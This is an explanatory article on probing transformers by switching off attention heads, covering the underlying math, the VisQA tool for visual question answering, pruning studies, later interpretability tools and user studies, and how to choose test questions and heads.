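# Probing a transformer with free-form questions and attention-head pruning

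## Attention heads and what it means to switch one off

Attention-head pruning is a way to find out which parts of a trained neural network an answer depends on. The network is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and an attention head is one of many small units in it that move information between positions in the input. A person asks the model a question, switches off one or more heads, then asks the same question again to see whether the answer changes. The model's weights do not change. *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) presented an early interactive tool for doing this with models that answer questions about images, and researchers now run much the same test on language and vision-language models with open weights.

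The test is possible because a transformer layer adds its heads' outputs together, and anyone can leave a term out of a sum.

### From a question to an answer

A transformer works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. It first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each. The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), uses vectors with 512 entries and adds a second vector to each one to encode the token's position in the sequence.

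Each position in the transformer carries one vector, which at any depth equals its starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, so only attention can move information from one position to another. In the question "What colour is the cup on the left?", the vector at the question mark can hold information about cups only if an attention head moved it there.

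After the last layer, a language model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to produce a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model emits a token, adds it to the input, and repeats the computation for the next one.

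### One head, and the sum over heads

Inside a head, three learned matrices turn the vector at position $i$ into three shorter vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between one position's query and another's key settles how much the first draws on the second. The value is what it draws. For head $h$:

$$A^{h}_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q^{h}_i \cdot k^{h}_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad r^{h}_i = \sum_j A^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_j$$

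$d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that number. The table of weights $A^h$ is the head's attention map. Each row sums to 1, so the result $r^h_i$ is a weighted average of values. In models that generate text, the softmax gives every later position a weight of zero, since a token must not depend on what comes after it.

Jaunet and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the name of the clothing item that is white?" The row for "clothing" holds one weight for each token. A head with large weights on "item" and "white" in that row combines the three words into something like a description of a single object.

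A layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices. The original transformer has eight per layer, with results of 64 numbers each. Vaswani and colleagues describe the next step as joining the eight results end to end and multiplying the long vector by an output matrix, $W_O$. Put that way, the heads look hopelessly mixed. Elhage and colleagues cut $W_O$ into one block per head and obtain the same quantity in a more useful form:

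$$\left[\,r^{1}_i,\ \dots,\ r^{H}_i\,\right] W_O \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} r^{h}_i\, W^{h}_O$$

The right-hand side has one term per head, and the layer adds their sum to the residual stream. Switching off the third head means dropping the third term. The other seven terms don't change, because all eight heads take their input from the stream as it was before the layer added anything to it.

That exactness lasts for only one layer. The network rescales the summed vector (layer normalisation), and every later layer computes its queries, keys and values from the altered stream. Some later heads may partly compensate for the missing term. The second run therefore reflects both the missing term and all the downstream changes caused by removing it.

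### Questions about images

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed a free-form version in which people write whatever question they like. They collected about 760,000 questions by asking online workers to stump a "smart robot" with something any human could answer from the picture. For photographs, 89.32% of the answers were a single word.

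Because the answers were so short, Agrawal and colleagues' own model could choose from the 1,000 most frequent ones, which covered 82.67% of the answers in the data. Many later VQA models also answered free-form questions by picking from a list. A version of the model that never received the image still scored 50.39%, against 57.75% for the best version that did. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image, which is one reason someone might want to look inside it.

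A transformer needs the image as vectors. In *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019), a separate detector finds 36 objects in the image and describes each by 2,048 numbers for its appearance plus the coordinates of its bounding box. Words and objects first pass through separate layers, then through cross-attention layers, where the queries come from the words and the keys and values from the objects, or the other way round. The model predicts the answer from the vector of a special token placed before the question, so the image can affect the answer only through cross-attention heads. This makes them an obvious target for pruning. VisQA uses a smaller variant of LXMERT.

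Most current vision-language models generate their answers as text, while others choose from a fixed list. The survey *From Image to Language* (2023) gives a formula for each. Given image $v$ and question $q$, a list-based model returns the answer $a$ with the highest $p(a \mid v, q)$. A generating model chooses its $n$-th token by the highest $p(a_n \mid v, q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$, so each choice depends on the tokens before it. In the experiments for *Unifying Vision-and-Language Tasks via Text Generation* (2021), two generating models beat their list-based counterparts by 6 and 6.2 points on questions whose best answer was outside a list of 3,129.

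The list of possible answers is more convenient for pruning because each answer has one score, which can be compared directly before and after. A generated answer is harder to compare because its wording can change while its meaning stays the same, or a different first token can be followed by a completely different answer.

### Removing heads to shrink a model, and removing them to test it

People first removed heads on a large scale to find out how many a model needs, largely without regard to any particular question. They were interested partly because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

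Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's term in the sum by a number $\xi_h$, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. One of their models translated English into French and had 96 heads in its encoder, the half of the network that processes the source sentence. They switched these heads off one at a time. The intact model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and half of those raised it.

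They then cut layers down to their single best head. For most layers this barely affected performance, but doing it to the last layer of attention from the decoder (the half that writes the translation) to the encoder lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. Finally, they removed heads from across the network, starting with those they estimated to matter least. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads without a noticeable drop in performance, and BERT, a language model tested on whether one sentence follows from another, could lose about 40%. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. A head whose removal has no effect is therefore, in their phrase, "redundant given the rest of the model", which doesn't mean it is useless.

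Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, pruned far more heads. They also gave each head a gate, but they learned which gates to close during training, with a penalty for each gate left open. On a standard English–Russian news benchmark, they pruned 38 of 48 encoder heads with a loss of 0.15 BLEU, and on film subtitles they pruned 44 of 48 with a loss of 0.25. The last heads they pruned tended to have a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

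The encoder kept training while the gates closed, so these figures do not measure the effect of removing heads alone. Voita and colleagues saw functions "drift" from pruned heads to surviving ones. For example, some heads that had tracked neighbouring words began to track syntax as well. This drift is useful for shrinking a model, but it makes what a head did in the original model harder to determine, because training has changed the model.

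Later work has misreported both papers. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, state that 70 to 90% of BERT's heads can be removed. But the highest share that Michel and colleagues report removing from BERT at once is 60%, on one sentiment task.

Attention heads can be switched off either to compress a model or to probe it. Compression aims to remove heads without changing the model's behavior, and the heads must be deleted outright because only deletion saves time. With half of BERT's heads deleted, Michel and colleagues measured a speed-up of 17.5% on large batches and 1.9% on single examples. Probing leaves the weights alone and switches heads off for one run. It is most informative when the model's answers change, preferably for some questions and not others.

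Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Chop Chop BERT*, compressed the VQA model VisualBERT by training a small module that skips layers depending on the question. This halved the parameters and reduced accuracy by less than 1%. They also probed the model by removing its 144 heads one at a time and measuring accuracy separately on twelve types of question. Removing any single head lowered accuracy on questions about whether an object is present by at most 0.79% of its original value, but removing one head in the fourth layer lowered accuracy on counting questions by 7.09%.

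The largest drop in the paper's results, 11.54%, came on questions about what objects are for. Every figure the paper gives for that type is a multiple of 1/52, which suggests that the intact model answered only about 52 such questions correctly. The drop then amounts to just six questions, so it should be read with some caution.

### When heads share keys and values

In the original design, each head has its own queries, keys and values. According to *HydraHead* (2026), modern large language models mostly use grouped-query attention instead, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head.

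Some models share key-value heads among query heads to generate text faster. For each new token, a model has to load the stored keys and values of all the earlier ones, which takes longer than the arithmetic. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) converted a large model to eight shared key-value heads per layer. This cut its time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while its average score fell from 47.2 to 47.1.

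In a model whose query heads share value heads, "one head" normally means one query head. Each query head has its own queries, attention map and block of $W_O$, and the layer's output is a sum with one term per query head, as written out in *TransMLA* (2025). Setting a query head's output to zero removes only that term. Interfering with a shared value head affects every query head in its group, which means four heads at once in a layer with 32 query heads in 8 groups. To interpret a claim that "head 5" matters in a recent model, readers need to know which kind of head the number refers to.

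### Remove, ask again, compare

Kadem and Zheng describe the test as removing a head, measuring the change in performance, and inferring whether the behaviour needed that head. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) applied this test to five current open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model a short record with a website's name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. They then replaced one query head's output with zeros at every position and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer's first token fell. For comparison, they did the same with questions that didn't require copying from the record, which asked what category the site belongs to, what "IP" stands for, or the answer to an arithmetic problem. They counted a head only if removing it hurt copying more than it hurt the other tasks. After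 further checks, 1 to 9 heads per model remained, out of totals of 128 to 1,152.

Kadir and colleagues could have made each of these choices differently. For example, a head's output can be replaced with zeros or with its average. A log-probability can fall a long way without changing the printed answer, so a tester who looked only at the answer would miss the drop.

The choice of comparison heads matters at least as much. In a pilot test for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when a model learns to reason, replacing five "reasoning" heads with their average output lowered a small model's score on competition mathematics from about 60 to about 50. Replacing a matched set of five "base" heads lowered the score by about as much, so the drop alone is not good evidence that the five reasoning heads are specifically responsible for the reasoning.

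## The interactive tools and what their users learned

VisQA lets a user type a question and switch off attention heads with the mouse, all on one web page. Jaunet and colleagues built it for people who train VQA models. They wanted to know whether a model works out its answer from the picture or relies on answers that were common in its training data, which they call exploiting bias. They had already compared trained models statistically over groups of similar questions, but they could not tell from the averages where the errors came from, so they designed VisQA for looking at one question at a time.

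### The model and its 136 heads

The small LXMERT in most of their work with VisQA has vectors of 128 entries and four heads in each attention layer. Nine layers handle only the words of the question, and five handle only the objects in the image. Five cross-modal layers then bring words and objects together. Each of these holds four sets of four heads: one set moves information from words to objects, one moves it from objects to words, one works among the objects and one among the words. That gives

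$$9\times 4 \;+\; 5\times 4 \;+\; 5\times(4\times 4) \;=\; 36+20+80 \;=\; 136.$$

Only 40 of the 136 attention heads carry information between the question and the picture. VisQA labels each head by type, layer and number, counting from zero, so LV_0_1 is the second head in the first layer that moves information from language to vision.

The pictures and questions come from GQA, a dataset whose questions were generated automatically from human descriptions of each image's contents. VisQA offers about 1,500 image–question pairs that the model did not see in training. GQA also labels each question with the operation it requires, such as selecting an object or querying a property, and VisQA uses these labels to show which kinds of question a head responds to.

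VisQA can draw the object detector's boxes and labels over the photograph. These are worth checking first, because if the detector has missed the object that the question is about, the attention heads receive little information about it.

Nobody can read 136 attention maps for every question, so VisQA reduces each to one number and a colour. This is the k-number, the share of positions needed to collect 90% of a head's attention. For a row of $N$ weights, sorted from largest to smallest as $a_{(1)}, a_{(2)}, \dots$, it is

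$$k \;=\; \frac{100}{N}\,\min\Big\{\,m \;:\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{(j)} \ge 0.9 \Big\}.$$

Suppose a row covers 20 positions and puts weights of 0.6 and 0.35 on two of them. Those two are enough to reach a total of 0.9, so $k$ is 10 (10% of the positions). If the row spreads its attention evenly, it needs 18 positions, and $k$ is 90. Each head has one $k$ per row, and the user chooses whether the head's colour shows the minimum, median or maximum. The minimum reveals a head that focuses sharply for one word and spreads its attention for the rest, which the median would hide. The colours change at 12, 25, 50 and 99, with the finest divisions at the focused end.

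The k-number measures how concentrated a head's attention is, not how much the head affects the answer. A head could attend to the question mark every time, and so have a very low $k$, but contribute almost nothing useful.

### One session

A VisQA user starts from a strip of images along the top of the page. The images are ranked by how many of their questions have a rare correct answer, since a model that relies on common answers will tend to get those questions wrong. The user loads an image with one of its GQA questions, or types a new question, and the page shows the model's five highest-scoring answers as bars. Next to the bars, the page shows how often each answer occurs for similar questions and, for GQA questions, the correct answer.

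The heads appear between the question and the answers as coloured squares, in the order the model computes them. Moving the mouse over a square opens that head's attention map. Moving it over a cell of the map highlights the matching box in the photograph, so the user can see which object a word draws on. Clicking the cell makes every head with weak attention there shrink and fade. The user can then see whether any head connects the word "knife" with the knife in the photograph without opening each map.

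To test a guess, the user clicks on the suspect heads, or selects every head of one colour, and presses "ask". The model runs again with uniform attention in those heads and returns a new set of five answers. Jaunet and colleagues wanted each reply within a couple of seconds, because a user may need to ask many times. The server has to run the model for every request, since users write their own questions and it cannot compute the answers in advance.

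VisQA can also save the attention maps from one run and subtract them from those of the next. Comparing "Is the train blue?" with "Is the train red?" in this way revealed a head that linked the colour word to a train only if the train had that colour. The subtraction works only when the two questions differ by a few words, because otherwise the rows and columns of the maps don't line up.

The developers drew their first lesson from the tool without pruning any heads. They asked whether a knife was in the top part of a photograph, and the model wrongly answered "yes" with more than 95% confidence. The detector had found no knife, and the head they inspected linked the word mostly to fruit. This led them to suspect that poor vision was preventing the model from learning to reason, and they tested this by training a second model on objects that people had marked by hand. The second model got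 about 80% of questions with rare answers right, compared with about 20% for the original. Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) argue in a companion paper that uncertain vision is a dominant obstacle to learning to reason in VQA.

A model that needs hand-marked objects cannot be used on new photographs, so Jaunet and colleagues started from its weights to train a third model on the detector's output. This model scored 57.8% on GQA, and they used it to test whether VisQA helps other people.

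### What six experts could predict

Jaunet and colleagues recruited six experts who had built deep neural networks but had not worked on the project. Each spent about two hours with the tool, beginning with a lesson in reading attention maps. The experts then worked through six image–question pairs. These pairs were balanced between successes and failures, common and rare answers, and cases where the developers did and did not suspect bias. The page hid the model's output, and the experts had to use everything else on it to predict whether the model would be right, what it would answer, and whether it was exploiting bias.

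The six experts were right about 75% of the time on whether the model would succeed, 61% on the exact answer, and 75% on bias. Each judged six pairs, making 36 judgements per question, so 75% corresponds to 27 correct judgements and 61% to 22. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from roughly 59% to 86% for the 75% figure and from 45% to 75% for the 61% figure. But the experts appear to have judged the same six pairs, so one easy pair could have added six correct judgements, and the real uncertainty is larger.

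The study also had no comparison group that saw only the picture, the question and the detected objects. An expert who noticed that the detector had missed the key object could have predicted a failure without looking at any attention heads. Jaunet and colleagues instead compare their figures with those from an earlier experiment by Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, in which people predicted a VQA model's exact answer 51% of the time. They warn that the participants were too different for a direct comparison. In the earlier experiment, explanations did not make the model easier to predict.

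The bias score needs more careful interpretation than the other two because nobody knows for certain when a model is exploiting bias. Jaunet and colleagues estimated this from answer frequencies. They counted a model as exploiting bias when it wrongly gave one of the 20% most frequent answers to that kind of question and the correct answer was among the 20% least frequent. A model that answers "yellow" to every question about bananas would pass as unbiased whenever the banana was yellow. The 75% therefore measures agreement with a frequency rule that can count a model as unbiased even when it isn't reasoning.

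Because the page hid the answers, the experts could not see whether switching off a head changed an answer. Their scores measure how well people read VisQA's displays, but not whether pruning adds anything. The developers themselves did the pruning reported in the paper, partly to follow up on the experts' remarks. They treat a user's finding on a single question as a clue to be confirmed or rejected with statistics outside the tool.

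The six experts agreed that the attention map was the most useful feature, especially the way it responded to the mouse. One said that filtering heads "speeds up the analysis". Four thought the least useful part was a panel of charts showing how a head's k-number varies over the whole dataset, which they found hard to understand. The others used it to notice when a head was behaving unusually. Two of the six felt overwhelmed at first.

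They also asked for VisQA to add a quick way to move to a similar question or image, to see whether a behaviour recurred, and some sign of how much each head influences the answer. They proposed estimating this influence from gradients and showing it by the size of the square.

### What later tools let a user change

Kadem and Zheng conclude in their survey that attention displays are good for forming hypotheses, but that finding out which patterns drive a model's behaviour requires an intervention. Most of the tools that followed VisQA are better for forming hypotheses.

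*T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for people who fine-tune language models. *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022), built at Intel and Microsoft, is a vision-language tool and the closest of the group to VisQA in subject. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) traces a language model's prediction of the next token back through its layers. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application for non-specialists that was tested with students. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses four worked cases to explain a tool for studying single heads, which Anthropic released in May 2026.

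| Tool | Described by | What the user can change | Can the user switch off heads? | Evaluation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisQA | Jaunet and colleagues | Image, question, heads | Yes | Six experts predicted the model's behaviour |
| T3-Vis | Li and colleagues | Example from a dataset, heads | Yes | Twenty researchers watched a demonstration |
| VL-InterpreT | Aflalo and colleagues | Image and text, in its later version | No | None reported |
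| LM Transparency Tool | Tufanov and colleagues | Model, sentence, threshold for what counts as important | No | None reported |
| ELIA | Eidt and Feldhus | Prompt | No, but it displays ablations of learned features | Eighteen students rated it and took a test |
| HeadVis | Luger and colleagues | Text, in Anthropic's internal version | No | None reported |

T3-Vis shows the heads as a grid with one row per layer. To prune a head, a user points at it and clicks a close icon, then sees the effect on the selected example. Li and colleagues list five other tools for language models from 2019 to 2021, none of which allowed pruning. T3-Vis also gives each head a score, close to what VisQA's experts asked for, that estimates from gradients how much the model's error would change without that head. A user can start with the high-scoring heads instead of the ones with striking attention maps.

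Neither of the two case studies that Li and colleagues describe uses the pruning control. In one, researchers looked at the highest-scoring heads of a model that summarises news articles, and saw that words attended strongly to other occurrences of the same word, such as "victim" to "victim". They took this as a hint for designing better summarisers. They don't report removing those heads to see whether the model would choose different sentences.

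In the first version of VL-InterpreT, users could view only 100 examples, which its developers had already run through a model, saving all the attention maps. A later version runs the model live on the user's own text and images. The tool also lets users rank attention heads by a measure they define. Aflalo and colleagues looked for heads whose attention to a person's name matched that person's outline in the picture, and found a close match in the eighth layer.

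They also use attention maps to explain mistakes. For example, when a model described a maroon garment as white, the map showed attention on some white feathers in the picture, so it is a reasonable guess that the feathers caused the error. A user of the live version could test this by painting over the feathers and asking again. But VL-InterpreT can't switch off attention heads, so the user couldn't test whether the answer depended on the head in the display.

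Similar viewers now exist for large vision-language models that generate text. *LVLM-Interpret* (2024) combines attention maps with other ways of relating an answer to parts of the image. The tool in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (2024) takes an image and a question and marks the image patches that most influenced the answer. It needs only one run of the model.

The LM Transparency Tool also avoids repeated runs. It calculates how much each head added to the vector at a given position, keeps the contributions above a threshold, and draws them as a graph from the input to the prediction. Tufanov and colleagues say this is about 100 times faster than replacing components one by one, which takes a separate run for each. However, the method doesn't show what the model would do without a head, because it divides up a sum the model has already computed and never runs the later layers with that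 head's contribution removed.

For each head, the tool draws a contribution map next to the attention map. The two can look very different because a row of attention weights always sums to 1, even in a head that adds almost nothing to the result, whereas the contributions sum to the head's estimated importance at that step. The contribution map is therefore a better guide than VisQA's colours to which heads are worth switching off, but users have to switch them off in other software.

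ELIA works mostly with other parts of the model. It uses features, which are patterns that a small separate network has learned to find in the model's internal activity, and shows the user what happens when it removes particular paths between them. Eidt and Feldhus found, on a set of prompts, that removing the features and paths their method singled out changed the output probability much more than removing random ones. They acknowledge that a fuller picture may require richer tools for intervening.

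HeadVis shows how much a person can learn about an attention head by changing only the text. Luger and colleagues were puzzled by a head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended between places and people without an obvious rule. When they typed sentences in which one item did not belong, the head attended to that item. For example, in a list of otherwise European countries, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia. They then generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, although one was not. In 98% of these, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others.

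They went back to a passage about a trip to Zambia, where the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Across the 51 other African countries they tried, the median weight was 0.27. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a", which no one could have guessed from the words alone.

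These controlled experiments are good evidence about what the head attends to. They do not show that any of the model's answers depend on the head, because Luger and colleagues measured attention weights and left the head in place. HeadVis also gives a reason to be cautious about removing heads. One head that earlier work had linked to the width of a line of text turned out also to join the pieces of long words and of years such as 1776, so switching it off would interfere with all three functions.

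### Whether the displays help people

Luger and colleagues support HeadVis with case studies, and *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review, reports that VL-InterpreT was also validated with case studies. A case study shows that the people who built a tool can find something with it, but there is little evidence on whether others can.

Li and colleagues collected comments from 20 language researchers during a demonstration of T3-Vis. Many liked the display of attention in long documents, and some worried about how much information the two-dimensional plots discard. A few wanted to try the tool on their own data, but none of them had used it yet.

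Eidt and Feldhus tested 18 computer science undergraduates, who used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. Those with the least experience of language models scored 95%, and those with the most scored 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and suggest that ELIA's explanations, which a second AI model writes, narrowed the gap. But almost everyone scored near full marks, so the test could hardly have detected a gap. They also don't report a group that used the pages without the explanations.

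The students' ratings are more informative. They gave their lowest rating for ease of use to a heatmap showing which input words influenced the output, and several found static heatmaps confusing. VisQA's experts had unanimously preferred a heatmap. The disagreement could be because the experts were specialists who had already had a lesson, or because their heatmap responded to the mouse.

*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) tested attention displays on five medical experts. Each expert sorted 200 research articles by type of study while seeing a model's prediction. The software marked the words the model attended to most with a shaded background, darker text or a bar under each word. A further condition left the text plain. After each article, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the marked words had been.

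The experts gave low ratings, such as an average of 2.58 for background shading on systematic reviews. Bars averaged only 1.75 on those reviews, even though bar length is the most precise of the three ways to show a quantity. The experts found the model's stated probability far more helpful, rating it above 4 on average in every condition. Plain text also left them least frustrated and most satisfied with their own performance, perhaps because they were used to it.

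Carvallo and colleagues measured what the experts thought of the displays but did not report whether the displays helped them classify articles more accurately. Their software averaged the attention of all the heads in the last layer, which would obscure any head with a specific function. The result is evidence against using attention as an explanation for busy doctors, but it is less relevant to a researcher who inspects heads one at a time. None of these studies compared people who could switch off heads with people who could only look at them.

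### Who can switch off a head

A person can switch off a head if they have the weights and run the model themselves, or if whoever runs it provides hooks. Hooks are points in the program where outside code can read or replace a value. The LM Transparency Tool uses hooks from TransformerLens, a library that supports many open models. Adding a supported model takes one line in a settings file, but for any other model the user has to write the code that connects it to the tool. Tufanov and colleagues tested their tool with models of up to 30 billion parameters, and warn that models too large for one machine may not work.

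VisQA is limited instead by how many heads fit on the screen. The largest model that Jaunet and colleagues loaded was the full LXMERT, which has 12 heads where the small one has four. By the count used above, that is 408 squares. They expected that still larger models would need some heads filtered out before display.

Users of a closed model can change only their prompts. Anthropic's staff can type any sentence into HeadVis and see how the attention heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 respond to it, while the public demonstration shows stored results for some of those heads. Luger and colleagues put online all the heads of Gemma 3 1B, a small model with open weights. Anyone can also download that model and intervene in it with their own code.

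VisQA's model correctly chose "mirror" when asked whether an object was a mirror or a sofa, but then answered "no" when asked whether the same image contained a mirror. A customer of a closed model could find such a contradiction by asking two questions, but could not find out which attention heads were involved.

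## Choosing the question and the heads to test

Jaunet and colleagues found the contradiction about the mirror by typing their own question. The model had already correctly answered "Is this a mirror or a sofa", a question from GQA. But "mirror" is the correct answer to that question in 85% of cases in the dataset, so a model that ignored the picture and always answered "mirror" would be right just as often. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised anything. When they instead asked "Is there a mirror in this image?", which doesn't offer "mirror" as one of two options, the model answered "no".

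The two answers can't both come from recognising the mirror. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on the common answer the first time. This is plausible, but the "no" could have other causes.

The choice of question matters even more in tests that switch off heads. Suppose removing a head changes the answer to the dataset question from "mirror" to "sofa". The head may help the model recognize mirrors, or it may only help the model pick the more common of two words. Asking both questions, with and without the head, may show which.

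### What free questions cost

Unlike dataset questions, free-form questions have no recorded answer, so users have to look at the picture and decide which answer is right. This is easy for "Is there a mirror?" and harder for "What is the man doing?", where several answers are defensible. It is best to write down the right answer, and the wrong one to compare it with, before pruning any heads.

A person's question may also be worded quite differently from GQA's machine-written ones, and the model can fail because of the wording even if it could have answered the same question in the dataset's style. Language models have this problem too. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of the same set of words with several different prompts, and its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four.

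VisQA's model also chooses from a fixed list of frequent training answers. If the right answer is not on the list, the model will be wrong whichever heads are on. Yes/no questions avoid this problem, but guessing will get about half of them right if the two answers are equally common.

### Questions that differ in one respect

A single answer can have many explanations, so it helps to write a small set of questions that differ in one known way and to decide beforehand whether the right answer should change.

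Changing one word in a question can reverse the right answer while leaving nearly everything else the same, as in "Is the train blue?" and "Is the train red?" Jaunet and colleagues compared the attention maps for these two questions and found LV_1_0, the head that seemed to match colour words to trains, but they don't report switching it off. A further test could switch it off and ask both questions again. If the model depends on LV_1_0 to match colours to trains, it should now tend to give the same answer to both. If it still answers both correctly, it either never needed the head or can match colours to trains another way.

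Reordering or paraphrasing a question should not change the answer. "Is this a sofa or a mirror?" has the same answer as "Is this a mirror or a sofa?", so a model that changes its answer is responding to the order. Similarly, "Does this picture show a mirror?" tests whether the model is responding to the wording of the other mirror question. Another test is to ask each part of a two-part question separately, which is how Jaunet and colleagues discovered that the model was ignoring the first item in a question about knives and pizzas.

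Comparing attention maps also requires the questions to have the same number of tokens. In LV_1_0, the map has a column for each token and a row for each detected object. "Is the train blue?" and "Is the train red?" have the same number of tokens, so the colour word is in the same column in both maps. "Is the train dark blue?" has one more token, so subtracting its map would compare "dark" with "blue", then "blue" with the question mark, and every difference from there on would be meaningless. A rarer colour word that the tokenizer splits in two causes the same problem, and a new photograph changes the rows.

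If a method compares or exchanges a head's output between two prompts position by position, the prompts' token positions need to match. For this reason, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens. Comparing only the answers doesn't require matching positions.

### Checking the input before blaming a head

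The knife question shows how easily a tester could look for a faulty head when the fault is elsewhere. The model wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether the knife was in the top part of the photograph. Reliance on common answers, an obvious possible cause, doesn't explain the error. The correct answer to 67% of similar questions in GQA is "no", so a model following the frequencies would have answered correctly.

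The detector had missed the knife, so no attention head could have linked the word "knife" to a box with that label. A user who had not checked the detected objects might have wasted time switching off the heads that linked "knife" to fruit.

Jaunet and colleagues also trained two other models. The second model received objects marked by hand, and one of its heads linked the word "knife" to the knife. The third model, which again had to use the detector's output, linked the word to two boxes labelled as handles and correctly answered "no". It had enough information to answer without a box for the whole knife. A missing label is therefore a reason to suspect that a question was impossible to answer, but it isn't proof.

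Jaunet and colleagues had to search the whole layer in each model to find the corresponding heads. Training gives heads no fixed order, so corresponding heads can have different numbers in different models.

Pruning heads can change a model's answer even when the error comes from the input. The third model's answer to "What is the woman holding?" was "remote-control" instead of "hair dryer". The detector had missed the hair dryer but labelled other regions "television" and "knob", and the experts noticed heads that linked these to "holding" and "woman". With those heads pruned, the answer changed to "cell phone". This is fair evidence that the heads pushed the model towards "remote-control", but not that they caused the failure, since the answer was still wrong without them and the model still had no box for the hair dryer.

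The same check applies to the mirror, since Jaunet and colleagues don't mention whether the detector had found it. If it hadn't, "no" would be an understandable answer. Models that take in image patches directly have no list of labels for a tester to check, but the tester can at least try a second photograph in which the object is large and unobstructed.

### How far the heads depend on the wording

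A head that matters for one wording may not matter for another. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives quite different estimates of how often this happens, partly because the researchers changed different things about the prompt.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared prompts that give examples with prompts that give instructions. An example prompt might list Japan with Tokyo and Chile with Santiago before giving Egypt, while an instruction prompt says "Map a country to its capital city". They took each head's average output on prompts that worked, inserted it into prompts with no useful information about the task, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then compared the 20 heads with the largest effects for each kind of prompt. The two sets shared only 7 heads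 in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. That is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

Yang and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned version of the same 8-billion-parameter model. They looked for heads whose output, when translated into words, describes the task, and found that examples and instructions shared 73% of these heads. One head produced words like "cities" when the prompt asked for a capital and "companies" when it asked who makes a product.

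These results are less contradictory than they look. Yang and colleagues included a head if one of its top ten words fitted the task in at least 10% of the prompts, a lenient test that makes overlap easier to find. They also used only prompts that the model answered correctly. Davidson and colleagues kept only the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, so a head ranked 5th for one kind and 21st for the other didn't count as shared. The two groups were also looking for different kinds of head.

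Yang and colleagues found that prompts leading to wrong answers activated the task-describing heads more weakly, and that replacing those heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts repaired some of the failures. If a badly worded question barely activates a head, switching the head off will change little, even if the model relies on it for better wordings. It therefore makes sense to start with a wording that the model answers correctly, unless the error is the object of study.

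The format of the answer can matter more than the phrasing of the question. Feldhus and colleagues asked models to judge texts with either a rating from 1 to 5 or a label such as yes or no. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, then answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. For grammar judgements, the researchers found 17 important heads, of which 3 were important for both formats, 9 only for the rating and 5 only for the label. Paraphrasing the instructions made much less difference. Circuits (the components and connections that a search identifies as responsible for a behaviour) found with different paraphrases overlapped about as much as those found from two halves of the same data. Only renaming the prompt's fields reduced the overlap noticeably.

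Circuits in smaller and older models seem to depend more on phrasing. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced circuits in GPT-2 small for choosing a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The book on the table". They used 1,000 sentences built from several templates (fixed sentence patterns with slots for words). The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because nobody can try every way of phrasing the task.

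A person testing heads doesn't need to accept so strong a conclusion, because Wu and colleagues compared connections between components, and two circuits can contain the same heads with different connections. Michel and colleagues removed whole heads and found that the effects correlated above 0.5 between two test sets for the same task. Still, the average effect over a test set can be steady while the effect on individual questions varies a good deal.

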